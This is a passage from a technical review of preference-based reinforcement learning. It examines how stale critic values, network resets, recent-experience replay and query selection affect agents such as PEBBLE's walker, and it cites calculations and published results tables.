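At one gradient step per environment step, more than half of a uniform error remains at the walker's next refit, so errors can build up. If every refit raised all the rewards by the same amount, the error just after a refit would approach 2.5 times the error that a single refit causes. With a refit every 5,000 steps, as in B-Pref's robot-arm tasks, even the pattern with λ = 0.9 would keep a quarter of its size at the next refit.

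The lag also fades once the reward model stops changing. The walker's last refit is at step 190,000, and by the same formula, 0.04% of a uniform error remains at the end of a 500,000-step run. If stale values do lasting damage on this schedule, it must be through the behaviour they produce while the reward is still changing.

Eigenvalues describe how an error decays, but they can miss a delay before the decay starts. In the chain that ends at a goal, every eigenvalue is 0, yet s0 kept its whole value for two sweeps. With PEBBLE's target network, the correction would move back along a chain by about one state every 400 gradient steps. In a much longer chain, 20,000 gradient steps would remove nearly all the stale value from states within 25 steps of the goal, about half from a state 50 steps away, and almost none from a state 75 steps away. The lag is less severe for the walker because the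 reward model scores every step, so part of each value is correct as soon as the critic fits the new labels.

These figures come from an idealised calculation, not measurements. The calculation leaves out how a neural network generalises. Correcting the value of one posture also changes the values of similar postures, which can carry the correction backwards faster than the formula allows or spread an error to states that had none. The calculation also holds the policy fixed, but a real walker may stop hopping before the critic has finished correcting the value of a hop, and the correct values change as its behaviour does. Imperfect fitting slows the correction, since a real critic takes one small gradient step at a time and trails behind its targets. Finally, the target network averages the critic's weights, which is only roughly the same as averaging its values. Despite these limits, the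 calculation shows that PEBBLE's settings do not guarantee that the critic will catch up between two feedback sessions.

### Why the slowest error may matter least

The uniform error, the slowest in the table to shrink, does not change the actor's policy. Soft actor-critic's policy depends only on the differences between the values of actions in each state, and those differences stay the same if every value is 10 too high.

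Lee (2026), in *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration*, makes this precise for Q-value iteration, which repeatedly backs up every action value in a fully known, finite environment, assuming the best action at each next state. Adding a constant c to all the values before a backup adds γc to them afterwards, whatever the rewards, dynamics or current policy. A constant error therefore shrinks only by a factor of γ per backup, so the general guarantee can't be better than that. Lee removes this constant component and bounds the rate for the remaining error by the worst case over every order in which the best-looking policy might change. That rate is never slower than γ and can be faster.

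The analysis also covers a modified algorithm that cancels the slow uniform part at each step. Its values can converge faster, but from the same starting point it goes through the same sequence of greedy policies as the ordinary algorithm. The slow part therefore delays the convergence of the values without changing the greedy policy at any step. An earlier analysis, *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026), connects the faster rate to how soon value iteration finds the best policy.

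So the distance between old and new values overstates how much the lag affects behaviour, by an amount that depends on the environment. If the walker seldom moves between two groups of states, an error that favours one group fades almost as slowly as a uniform error, as the row for λ = 0.99 shows. Unlike a uniform error, it affects choices, because it makes actions that lead towards the favoured group look better than they are.

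The point matters especially for learned rewards, because a refit can shift the reward's arbitrary offset for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish two reward functions that rank all behaviour identically. Skalse and colleagues, who study this kind of ambiguity in general, argue that it is harmless if both functions lead to the same result when used.

If a refit adds 0.1 to every predicted reward, every correct value rises by 10. By the calculation above, the critic's values would still be about 6 too low after 20,000 gradient steps, but it would rank the actions correctly throughout. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predictions to have zero mean, which would remove most such shifts before they reached the agent.

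A change of scale is nearly as harmless. If a refit doubles every reward, the old values are half the correct ones but still rank the actions correctly. Until the values have grown, the bonus for randomness has relatively more weight, so the agent acts more randomly than it should.

### When a uniform shift does change behaviour

The argument so far depends on the critic being able to store a large shared offset without losing the small differences on top of it. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with three states, A, B and C, visited in a loop. The step from A to B earns a reward of 3, and the other steps earn nothing. At γ = 0.99 the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Almost all of each value is a shared offset of 100, and the states differ by only about one or two. A critic with errors of 2% could rank them in the wrong order.

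Naik and colleagues then tested shifted rewards on a queuing task that never ends, in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs based on their priority and the number of free servers. They made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy is the same in all five, but standard Q-learning behaved very differently across them. A variant that subtracts an estimate of the average reward behaved much the same in every version. The same pattern appeared in a fruit-catching game, including with a neural network as the critic. These shifts were in place from the start of training, whereas refitting the reward model shifts the rewards partway through, when the critic has already learned a different offset.

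*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) gives the same explanation: learning a large offset separately for every state causes errors that can hide the useful differences. Subtracting the buffer's mean reward after each relabeling may not remove the offset, because the buffer holds the behaviour of many past policies and its mean can differ from the current policy's average reward. Naik and colleagues show that if the subtracted average is wrong by k, every value keeps an offset of k / (1 − γ). They therefore adjust the average using the critic's prediction errors.

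A shift can also change how much the agent explores. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b to every reward in the buffer is equivalent to keeping the rewards and starting the critic lower by b / (1 − γ). After a positive shift, training raises the values of actions in the buffer while untried actions keep their low starting values, so the agent favors actions it has already tried. A negative shift makes untried actions look comparatively good, and in a maze with one distant reward it helped Q-learning more than a standard exploration bonus did.

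By this equivalence, a refit that adds 0.1 to every reward at γ = 0.99 acts like lowering all of the critic's values by 10. If the offset varied from one refit to the next, an agent could explore less after one session and more after the next, even though the teacher's preferences had not changed. This effect is plausible for PEBBLE but unproven, because Sun and colleagues did not test preference-based agents, and a network that generalises well would raise or lower its values for untried actions along with those for familiar ones.

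The clearest exception is a task where the agent can end the episode. Suppose falling over ends the walker's episode and the reward model gives each upright step −0.05. Staying up forever is worth −5 at γ = 0.99, while falling at once is worth about 0, so the best policy is to fall. Adding 0.1 to every prediction makes staying up worth +5, so the best policy is now to stay up, even though both reward models fit all comparisons between equally long clips equally well.

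Under the definitions that Skalse and colleagues use, the invariance fails when episodes can end. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, for some function Φ of the state, and never alters the best policy. A constant shift of c has this form if Φ equals −c / (1 − γ) in every state. But Φ has to be 0 wherever an episode ends, so a constant shift is not potential shaping if the agent can reach such a state.

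Imitation learning has the same problem, called survival bias. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) explain in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that an agent whose rewards are always negative may end the episode as early as it can, while one whose rewards are always positive may learn only to stay alive. Christiano and colleagues had a different reason for removing variable-length episodes from their robot tasks. Ending an episode when the robot falls reveals information about the task that the teacher never gave, so they replaced the early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. This change also made it much safer to shift all rewards by a constant. PEBBLE's walker is similarly safe because its episodes last 1,000 steps whether or not it falls, provided the critic treats the time limit as an interruption and not as the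 end of all reward.

### Two moving parts in one target

The lag argument is that the value function corrects slowly and that changing the reward disturbs an already unstable learning process. Each relabeling changes all the targets at once, and the actor keeps learning from the critic while the critic adjusts.

While the critic is being corrected, the actor may follow a reward that no version of the model produced. After one sweep, the critic's values in the chain were 0.81, 0.9 and 0, which are the correct values for a reward of 0.9 on arriving at s2 and nothing anywhere else. The old model rewarded the goal and the new one rewards nothing, but an agent following the partly corrected critic heads for s2. After the second sweep, the values match a reward of 0.81 for arriving at s1. An agent that collects experience during the correction fills its buffer with behaviour suited to these temporary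 targets.

Blondé and colleagues describe the general problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator trains alongside the agent, so the reward keeps changing. A Bellman target therefore changes with the learned reward as well as with the bootstrapped value, which changes in any such algorithm. Errors in the reward accumulate like the critic's own errors because both enter the discounted sum at every future step, so a discount factor close to 1 makes the value estimates more variable.

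Stale labels can't explain their agent's instability. It stores no rewards and computes each one from the latest discriminator when it draws a transition, so its labels are always at least as fresh as PEBBLE's, yet training was still fragile. A gradient penalty on the discriminator, which discourages the reward from changing steeply between similar states and actions, helped most. Without any such constraint, the agent had the worst results of all the variants they compared. Their analysis suggests that if nothing limits the steepness of the reward, small variations can compound from step to step until the value function varies wildly. They also cite a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, in which ordinary regularisers such as dropout often worked about as well as the gradient penalty.

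Two standard methods for handling rewards of changing size, rescaling returns by their running statistics and adapting the scale of the critic's outputs (Pop-Art), did not improve on the plain method. On two simulated robots, a hopper and a walker, both methods did significantly worse. Blondé and colleagues attribute this to old rewards that remain in the running statistics. The critic has to change quickly when the reward does and avoid learning from outdated rewards. Freshly computed labels help with the second requirement, but statistics gathered over the whole run hinder both. Old rewards can therefore still affect an agent that relabels through any running average of rewards, unless the agent recomputes that average from the new labels.

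This evidence applies only partly to preference-based learning. A discriminator changes continually in direct response to the agent, and it tends to overfit by giving high rewards in narrow peaks around the expert's data. PEBBLE's reward model changes only at refits, so the second part of the target moves in jumps, and the critic has time to recover after each one.

The pace of change mattered a great deal in a more recent experiment. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents with an additional reward about 5% as large as the main one. A language model set the weights of the additional reward's five components, such as avoiding collisions and spreading out. In a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks, teams without the additional reward succeeded in 74.4%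 of trials. With it, they succeeded in 15.2% when the language model reissued the weights every episode, 84.1% when the weights stayed fixed within each phase of training, and 86.7% when each update moved the weights only a fifth of the way to their new values.

Keddouri and colleagues list several causes for the collapse. One is that the reward changed faster than the value function could adapt, which they expect to cause trouble even without a replay buffer. Another is the buffer, which held up to 5,000 episodes with rewards computed from old weights. They did not relabel it, so the experiment doesn't separate the damage caused by stale values from the damage caused by stale labels. They also leave open how to bound the error in the targets given how fast the reward changes and how old the buffer is.

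With a simpler way of combining the agents' values, success on the same task fell much less, from 80.0% to 75.2%. In a foraging task that teams almost never solved without the additional reward, they reached 95.0% success with it, even when its weights changed every episode. A useful reward that keeps changing can evidently be much better than a steady one that gives the agent nothing to learn from, and a preference-based agent is in roughly this situation during its first few sessions.

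In a further test that comes closer to a single refit, Keddouri and colleagues took a trained team with a success rate of 80% and trained it for another 5,000 episodes with one of three new sets of reward weights, held fixed throughout. Success fell to 0.5% or less in all three cases. They conclude that changing the reward late in training destabilises an off-policy learner just as frequent changes do. The result fits the lag argument, but the test used only one trained team. It also had no control in which training resumed with the old weights, so restarting training may have caused some of the drop.

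## The case for resetting the networks as well

According to the lag argument, the error from stale value estimates shrinks with training. A more pessimistic view is that early rewards and feedback also affect a network's weights in ways that further training does not reliably undo, even when every label is correct. On this view, the agent should reinitialise some or all of its weights and train them on the relabeled buffer.

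### An agent that could not learn from its own data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) caused the problem deliberately in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let a soft actor-critic agent collect 100 transitions on a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those transitions before resuming ordinary training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

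Nobody would train an agent this way, but a milder version of the failure appeared with nine updates per step, which some people do use. When Nikishin and colleagues gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, the new agent learned quickly. The data was therefore good enough, but the old networks could not use it.

The primacy bias is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Off-policy agents are prone to it because a transition stored early can be sampled in more training batches than one stored late.

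Their remedy is to periodically reinitialise the last few layers of the agent's networks while keeping the replay buffer. They reset all of soft actor-critic's networks, including the target networks, every 200,000 steps because those networks are small. For SPR, an agent that learns Atari games from the screen, they reset only the final layer, every 20,000 steps. Across 26 games, resets raised SPR's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Soft actor-critic's score on simulated robots rose from 501 to 656, although the confidence intervals overlap.

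An agent that resets its critic must also reset the target network, or the new critic would relearn the old values from the old network's targets. Old reward labels would have a similar effect, so a preference-based agent needs to relabel its replay buffer whether or not it also resets its networks.

The rewards in all these tasks were fixed, so the experiments show overfitting to early data, not the survival of an old reward. They are still relevant to PEBBLE, which also trains soft actor-critic on a growing buffer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how often the agent updates its networks. With 32 updates per environment step, resets more than doubled soft actor-critic's performance. At one update per step, as assumed earlier for the walker, there is much less overfitting to undo. Even at 32 updates, resets helped little on the cheetah running task because the agent already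 learned it reliably.

One of the failures does resemble stale value. In a task where a walker has to stand, the value estimates of an agent learning from images grew far too large. Nikishin and colleagues found that such estimates can stay abnormal for hundreds of thousands of steps, and that resets let the agent find a stable solution. The decay rates in the previous section assume a critic that fits its targets, so they may not apply to a critic with such inflated estimates.

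### Labels corrected too late

An experiment in image classification is a closer analogue of relabeling. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, starting with only wrong labels. They corrected a fixed number of labels after each pass through the data until all were correct after 1,000 passes, then trained the network for another 1,500 passes.

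The network whose labels were corrected during training learned the new labels almost completely. Its error on the training images was 0.20%, compared with 0.17% for a network that had seen correct labels throughout. On new images, its error was 19.2%, compared with 14.8%. Long training on correct labels had corrected the network's answers on the training examples but did not repair its ability to generalise from them.

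For a critic, this would mean accurate values for the stored transitions and less accurate ones elsewhere. That could harm the policy, because the actor is updated using the critic's values for actions the agent has not tried in a given state.

Adding data gradually did more damage than wrong labels, however. When Igl and colleagues started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest, with correct labels throughout, the error on new images reached 23.4%. A replay buffer grows in much the same way, whether or not the reward changes. So even if an agent's networks suffer lasting damage, changing rewards may be the smaller cause.

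Their explanation is that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are somewhat useful for the new task. In a follow-up experiment, they trained networks on partly wrong data, then on correct data, and measured how useful the early features were for predicting the correct labels. Features that supported about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, but those that supported around 60% markedly reduced final performance, presumably because they were useful enough for the network to keep even though they didn't generalise well.

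If the same holds for critics, an early reward model that is half right could do more lasting damage than one that is nearly useless. The finding also counts against loss of plasticity, a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn anything new, as the main cause here. If it were the main cause, the nearly useless early training should have hurt as well. In reinforcement learning, though, bootstrapping may add some loss of plasticity. Nikishin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that value networks become less expressive as they train on their own estimates.

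The analogy is weaker for PEBBLE's walker than for an agent that learns from images. The walker's networks receive posture and speed directly, so they have fewer features to learn and can relearn them more easily.

Igl and colleagues also propose a less disruptive alternative to a reset, in which they train a new network to imitate the old network's policy and values and then continue training with the new one. In the image experiment, a fresh network trained only on the damaged network's predictions for the training images recovered the accuracy of undisturbed training. In reinforcement learning, the same method improved PPO's performance on levels of several games that were not used in training.

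If a preference-based agent's new critic is trained to imitate the old one just after the reward model is refit, it also copies values learned under the previous reward model. The new critic would have better features but would still assign the one-legged hop its outdated value. Resetting the critic and relearning from the relabeled buffer is slower, but it does not train the new critic to match the old one's outputs.

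### Old comparisons in the reward model

The reward model may need a reset as much as the critic does. Lee and colleagues keep every comparison in the reward model's training set, so the model trains on early comparisons far more than on late ones.

Suppose each of the walker's ten refits draws the same number of comparisons. The first session's answers fill the whole first refit, half of the second, a third of the next, and so on down to a tenth of the last. Over the run, they receive

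(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 29%

of the training. The tenth session's answers receive a tenth of one refit, or 1% of the total, although they concern the behaviour the agent has now.

A new reward model trained once on the complete set would give each session a 10% share of the training. This takes little work, since the teacher doesn't have to answer anything again and 1,400 comparisons are a small dataset. The old comparisons would still be in the set, and if they are themselves misleading, the remedy is to drop them, as Christiano and colleagues did in their main Atari runs.

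Some evidence suggests that the network with the least data is the one to reset. In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) studied agents that learn mostly from transitions generated by a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do. On a hopping robot, periodically resetting the agent worsened its performance, while similar resets helped ordinary soft actor-critic with the same 32 updates per step. Training the world model five or ten times as often as usual also seriously hurt performance. At ten times the usual rate, resetting part of the world model improved results on three of four robots.

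They attribute this to the agent having plenty of generated data, whereas the world model had to learn from limited real experience. A reward model also has little data to learn from, only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. But PEBBLE's agent trains on real stored transitions, as Nikishin and colleagues' agents did, so the analogy does not show that its critic is safe from overfitting. The benefit was also much smaller for a second algorithm, DreamerV2, whose average score on 20 control tasks rose only from 762 to 783.

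Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use resets in preference-based learning itself. When choosing questions for the teacher, their method, PoLiCER, prioritises segments that the current policy is likely to produce. Many other methods ask about old segments that the current policy would be unlikely to produce, a mismatch that Hu and colleagues had also criticised.

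This choice has its own risk. If the walker is hopping, the teacher mostly compares hops with other hops. The reward model learns which hop is better but gets little information about long strides, so its predictions for them are close to guesses. Heo and colleagues argue that such localised guidance leads to overestimation, as the model overfits to early feedback. This could happen because the actor is trained to choose actions with high values, so it favours those whose rewards are guessed too high, and bootstrapping passes the errors back to earlier states.

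PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model and its Q-function selectively, based on the critic's outputs rather than a fixed schedule. Nikishin and colleagues had suggested improving on their own schedule by basing resets on feedback from the learning system. The critic's outputs are a sensible signal because errors too small to notice in a single predicted reward add up over a long run.

It also makes sense to reset the reward model and the critic together, because a reinitialised reward model may learn a different arbitrary offset from its predecessor, and a critic kept from before would have to adjust its value estimates to the shift.

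PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing preference-based methods on locomotion and robotic manipulation tasks. This is the most direct evidence for resets when the reward is learned, but the result is for the whole method, and better queries could explain much of the gain. Even a gain from the reset alone would not show whether the old reward model or the old critic had caused the problem.

Overfitting is also only one possible reason a reward model predicts rewards poorly for new behaviour. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to the limited range of behaviour in the stored comparisons, because a reward model is reliable only on behaviour similar to what it was trained on. If this is right, a fresh model trained on the same comparisons will be unreliable on the same behaviour, and collecting new experience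 will help more than resetting the weights.

### What a fresh critic gains and loses

Resetting the critic removes all its stale values, but also its correct ones. Suppose a refit lowers the reward for the one-legged hop, raises it for two-legged walking and leaves it unchanged for standing. A newly initialised critic gives all three a value near zero, including standing, whose reward did not change.

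| Behaviour | Old value | Correct value after the refit | Error if the critic stays | Error after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hop | 50 | 20 | +30 | −20 |
| Standing | 40 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Two-legged walking | 45 | 70 | −25 | −70 |

Resetting the critic helps only for the hop. In general, a critic reset to zero starts closer to the correct value than the existing critic only if refitting the reward model has changed that value by more than the magnitude of the new value. A small adjustment to a mature reward model will rarely change it that much.

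The old critic has smaller errors, but it ranks hopping first and so steers the actor towards the behaviour the teacher has just rejected. The new critic has no systematic bias towards hopping. Much of its error also comes from underestimating all actions by a similar amount, which does not affect the choice between them.

Whether to reset the actor is a separate decision. If only the critic is reset, the walker still hops, at least at first, and the new critic learns the value of hopping under the new reward, which helps improve the policy. But if the actor keeps training while the critic's values are mostly noise, it can lose useful skills such as balance. Resetting the actor too removes both the hopping and the balance. A cautious compromise would be to freeze the actor until the new critic's values are more reliable.

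### The reset after PEBBLE's exploration phase

The change from exploration to learned rewards should be the best moment to reset the critic, because its values at that point come from a bonus for unfamiliar postures, which has no particular connection with walking. According to *RIME*, PEBBLE resets its critic at this transition and keeps only the policy from the exploration phase.

Even here, the reset has a drawback. *RIME* reports that performance falls sharply at the transition when the teacher makes mistakes, and that PEBBLE's critic reset makes the fall worse. The new critic learns from a reward model that has seen only a few unreliable answers, so it guides the policy poorly and erases what the policy gained from exploration. *RIME* also cites related work in which agents with a randomly initialised critic quickly forgot a policy they had been given.

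*RIME* solves this by warm-starting the reward model, which learns to predict the exploration bonus during exploration. To fit the bonus to the range of the model's tanh output, *RIME* subtracts the mean, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to [−1, 1]. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, a bonus of 3 becomes 0.67. When the teacher's first comparisons arrive, the critic is already consistent with the reward model, so the agent can keep both along with the policy.

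In tests on a walker and a four-legged robot with 30% wrong answers, the warm start led to a smaller drop in performance and a faster recovery. *RIME* also measured the warm start's effect on final performance, with and without the paper's method for filtering out suspicious comparisons and reversing the most implausible ones. The figures are averages over five runs, given as returns for the walker and success rates for a robot arm that presses a button.

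| Method | Walker, 10% wrong answers | Walker, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93% | 22% |
| With warm start | 821 | 483 | 93% | 26% |
| With filtering and reversal | 688 | 457 | 97% | 65% |
| With both | 909 | 741 | 100% | 80% |

On its own, the warm start raised the walker's return by 72 and 52 points, less than the variation between runs. Combined with filtering, it added 221 and 284 points. Most of its benefit therefore seems to come from helping the filter recognise wrong answers early, rather than from a smoother transition for the critic. Because the warm start changes the reward model's initial weights and keeps the old critic, these figures don't isolate the effect of a critic reset.

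*RIME* does almost the opposite of a reset, deliberately carrying an old reward into the new reward model. Each feedback session on the walker task in these experiments adds only 50 or 100 comparisons. If these give no information about a posture, the model will probably still rate it by how unfamiliar it was during exploration, and relabeling will write that rating into the buffer. The results suggest that a coherent old reward can be a better starting point than random weights, at least when the teacher is unreliable.

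### How long recovery takes

Agents recover from a network reset because they keep the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically emptying the buffer was highly detrimental. With the buffer intact, their soft actor-critic agents could regain their previous performance within a few thousand steps.

Those agents made 32 updates per step, so 3,000 steps of recovery correspond to 96,000 updates. If the number of updates limits recovery, a walker that makes one update per step would need 96,000 steps, nearly five times the interval between its feedback sessions. It could recover in fewer steps by pausing to train on stored experience after the reset, but this would take extra computation and risk the overfitting that resets are meant to correct.

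If the actor forgot how to stand, a slow recovery would also waste part of the teacher's budget, because the next session's clips would show little worth comparing.

Resetting at every refit therefore makes little sense on the walker's schedule. A single reset after the last refit would be much more likely to help, because the agent would still have 310,000 of the run's 500,000 steps to recover. Nikishin and colleagues found that even one reset sometimes helps. But ordinary training would remove nearly all the stale value in that time anyway, so the reset would be worthwhile only if it cured overfitting or poor features.

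However, an agent that receives feedback indefinitely has no last refit, so it would need a rule like PoLiCER's to decide when the old networks have become a worse starting point than new ones.

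## The case that old experience and overestimated values matter more than old labels

Relabeling ensures that every label comes from the latest reward model, but that model can still be wrong about a transition, in which case the critic learns the mistake from consistent data. The lag argument and the case for resets both treat the relabeled buffer as correct and are about how the networks can catch up with it. Relabeling also leaves the buffer full of behaviour that the agent no longer produces. On this view, an agent that already relabels has most to gain from better-chosen comparisons and experience, and from more cautious value estimates.

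Hu and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two kinds of error. Let ε be the reward model's average error, and let α be the average gap between the critic's estimates and the correct values under the learned reward. Both averages cover the states and actions that the current policy visits. The critic's average error, compared with the policy's values under the true reward, is then at most

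ε / (1 − γ) + α

Stale value is part of α, so more training or a reset can reduce it. Relabeling has no effect on the first term, which would remain even if the critic were perfect.

The proof assumes that one more step under the policy leaves the mix of states unchanged, which is roughly true of a walker with a steady gait. The bound also leaves out actions the policy doesn't yet take, and an agent needs good estimates of some of those to improve.

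### Comparisons of abandoned behaviour

Hu and colleagues argue that most methods ask the teacher to compare behaviour that the current policy would rarely produce, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. In their example, a robot is learning to grasp blocks while the teacher's answers concern how to avoid hurting people. These answers improve the reward model overall but don't help the robot learn to grasp.

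Many methods choose the pairs of segments on which several reward models disagree most, since labels for those pairs should be the most informative. In practice, these methods often do little better than choosing pairs at random. This could be because the models disagree most about strange behaviour from early in training, so resolving the disagreement changes rewards that the agent no longer encounters.

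Hu and colleagues calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the segments that PEBBLE showed the teacher. On two walker tasks and a cheetah task, this likelihood was low. When they showed the teacher only recent segments and changed nothing else, the likelihood rose substantially and the agents performed much better.

Query-policy alignment (QPA) picks pairs of segments at random from the latest episodes, usually the last ten. B-Pref's code keeps a separate buffer for choosing segments, so this change only requires shrinking that buffer. Collecting new episodes just for the teacher would match the current policy more exactly but would use extra simulator steps.

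Performance declined when a fifth or a half of the pairs came from the whole history instead. A recent window of 50 episodes was too wide to bring any improvement on a running task for the four-legged robot, while a very small window may yield pairs too similar for the reward model to learn much from.

### Recent experience in half of every batch

QPA applies the same idea to the critic. Ordinary replay samples transitions uniformly from the whole buffer, so most of each batch comes from old behaviour. QPA's hybrid replay draws half of each batch from the whole buffer and half from the recent episodes used for the teacher's comparisons.

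At step 190,000 of a walker run, the last ten episodes contain 10,000 transitions, about 5% of the buffer. Hybrid replay raises their share of a batch to about 53%, so the critic trains on each recent transition ten times as often as under uniform sampling, and on each older one half as often. More of its training therefore covers the region where the reward model has the most recent comparisons.

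The ablation varied how much of each batch came from recent experience, with relabeling on throughout. Performance dropped when the whole batch was sampled from the full buffer, and it stayed about the same when the recent share rose from 50% to 80%. The choice of transitions used to train the critic therefore matters even when all their labels are current.

Part of the effect may be unrelated to learned rewards. Adding hybrid replay to PEBBLE without changing the comparisons slightly improved results on some tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest this reflects the general advantage of training on data close to the current policy. The larger gains came from combining hybrid replay with recent comparisons.

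The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Performance is measured by return for the simulated robots and by success rate for the door-opening robot arm. SURF adds the reward model's own confident judgements to the teacher's.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Soft actor-critic, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
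| Walker-walk, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk, 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah-run, 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand, 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid-stand, 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-open, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row, and its lead over PEBBLE on the walker is large. On the door task, its lead of about five points is much smaller than the variation between runs. QPA's scores also reflect a third component, which cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips from each pair that the teacher compared. This helped on most tasks, so recent experience doesn't explain the whole lead. In a separate test with 100 answers from two people, QPA again learned the cheetah task better than PEBBLE.

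QPA returns to uniform replay after the last feedback session, which suggests that Hu and colleagues see the extra weight on recent experience as useful mainly while the reward is still changing. On some tasks with the four-legged robot, QPA initially outperformed soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, then stalled when feedback stopped. When feedback continued throughout training, QPA often learned faster than the agent trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues think the learned reward may contain longer-term information that suits the current policy. That would explain the stall, because the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fitted to the behaviour of the last few sessions.

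### New behaviour near the current policy

Comparing recent behaviour helps only if that behaviour is varied enough. If a walker has hopped for the last ten episodes, the teacher can only compare hopping with more hopping. *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* aims to widen this narrow range of comparisons. The reward model's errors on behaviour close to the current policy's do the most harm, because they determine where the next policy update goes.

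The proposed method, PPE, explores more in thinly sampled regions near the current policy. It also shows the teacher a mix of trajectories, some similar to those in earlier comparisons and some different. On a range of continuous control tasks, PPE used both comparisons and simulator steps more efficiently than the methods it was tested against.

*Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024), an earlier version of the work, likewise found that encouraging diversity in the feedback helped substantially. This can be reconciled with QPA's result that a wider choice of segments did harm, because QPA's extra variety came from the agent's past, whereas PPE's comes from what the agent might do next. A clip of the walker trying a slightly longer stride and a clip of it thrashing on the floor in the first episode may be equally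 unfamiliar to the reward model, but the first is much more useful because it is still relevant to the policy.

Other methods treat old experience differently. *SENIOR* (2025) gives the agent a bonus for reaching states that are common in the preference data but rare in its own experience, and reduces the bonus over time. *UBP2* (2026) still takes candidate pairs from the replay buffer without favouring recent ones, and ranks them by how likely one segment is to be preferred, with a bonus where the reward models disagree. It is therefore still an open question how useful old behaviour is for the teacher's comparisons.

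### How a critic magnifies a reward error

A critic trained by bootstrapping tends to overestimate values even when the reward is correct, because the actor favours actions that the critic overrates by accident. Suppose ten actions are all worth 10, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 11.5 on average. If this kind of selection adds only 0.1 at every step, bootstrapping accumulates the errors to

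0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + 0.99³ × 0.1 + … = 9.9

A common defence is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in each target. This works against errors that differ between the critics. But both learn from the same reward model, so taking the lower estimate can't remove an error in the reward.

A learned reward also weakens the usual way of correcting an overrated action. With a true reward, the agent tries the action, receives less than it expected and lowers its estimate. But if the reward model overrates the action, trying it returns the same inflated prediction, so the error can persist until the teacher compares a clip that shows the action.

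*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how these faults compound. Too few comparisons produce an inaccurate reward model, so the critic learns from inaccurate rewards. The buffer covers only a tiny part of the possible states and actions, so the critic has to extrapolate to the rest and may give untried actions unrealistic values. Bootstrapping passes those values back to earlier states. The policy then gets worse, and so does the experience used for the next comparisons.

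Overestimation also appears on real robots. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examined HIL-SERL, a method in which a person can take over when the robot is going wrong. In successful episodes that included a takeover, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the value of the robot's mistakes on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114 relative to the return that followed. The error arose because bootstrapping carried the reward for the eventual success back to the mistakes before the takeover, not because reward labels were old.

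The paper's method, PACT, uses preferences to lower the values of those mistakes. Its estimates fell below the observed return on all five tasks, and on four the gap was larger than HIL-SERL's. The low estimates may be reasonable, because a person rescued these episodes and the robot alone might have achieved less.

Shortening the critic's horizon also limits the damage. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, lowers the discount factor for the transitions whose value estimates vary most. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95, for instance, cuts the largest effect a constant reward error can have on a value estimate from 100 times the error to 20 times. But the agent then gives less weight to real long-term consequences.

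### Letting the critic shape the reward model

An earlier paper, *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), trains the reward model with the critic's performance in mind. It treats this as a bilevel problem. The inner problem is to train the critic and the actor on the current reward, and the outer problem is to choose a reward that makes the resulting critic agree with the teacher.

MRN uses the critic to predict preferences between segments. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it replaces each segment's total reward with the critic's value for that segment's first state and action.

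1. A copy of the critic takes one gradient step on transitions labeled by the current reward model.
2. The method measures how well the copy predicts the teacher's recorded choices.
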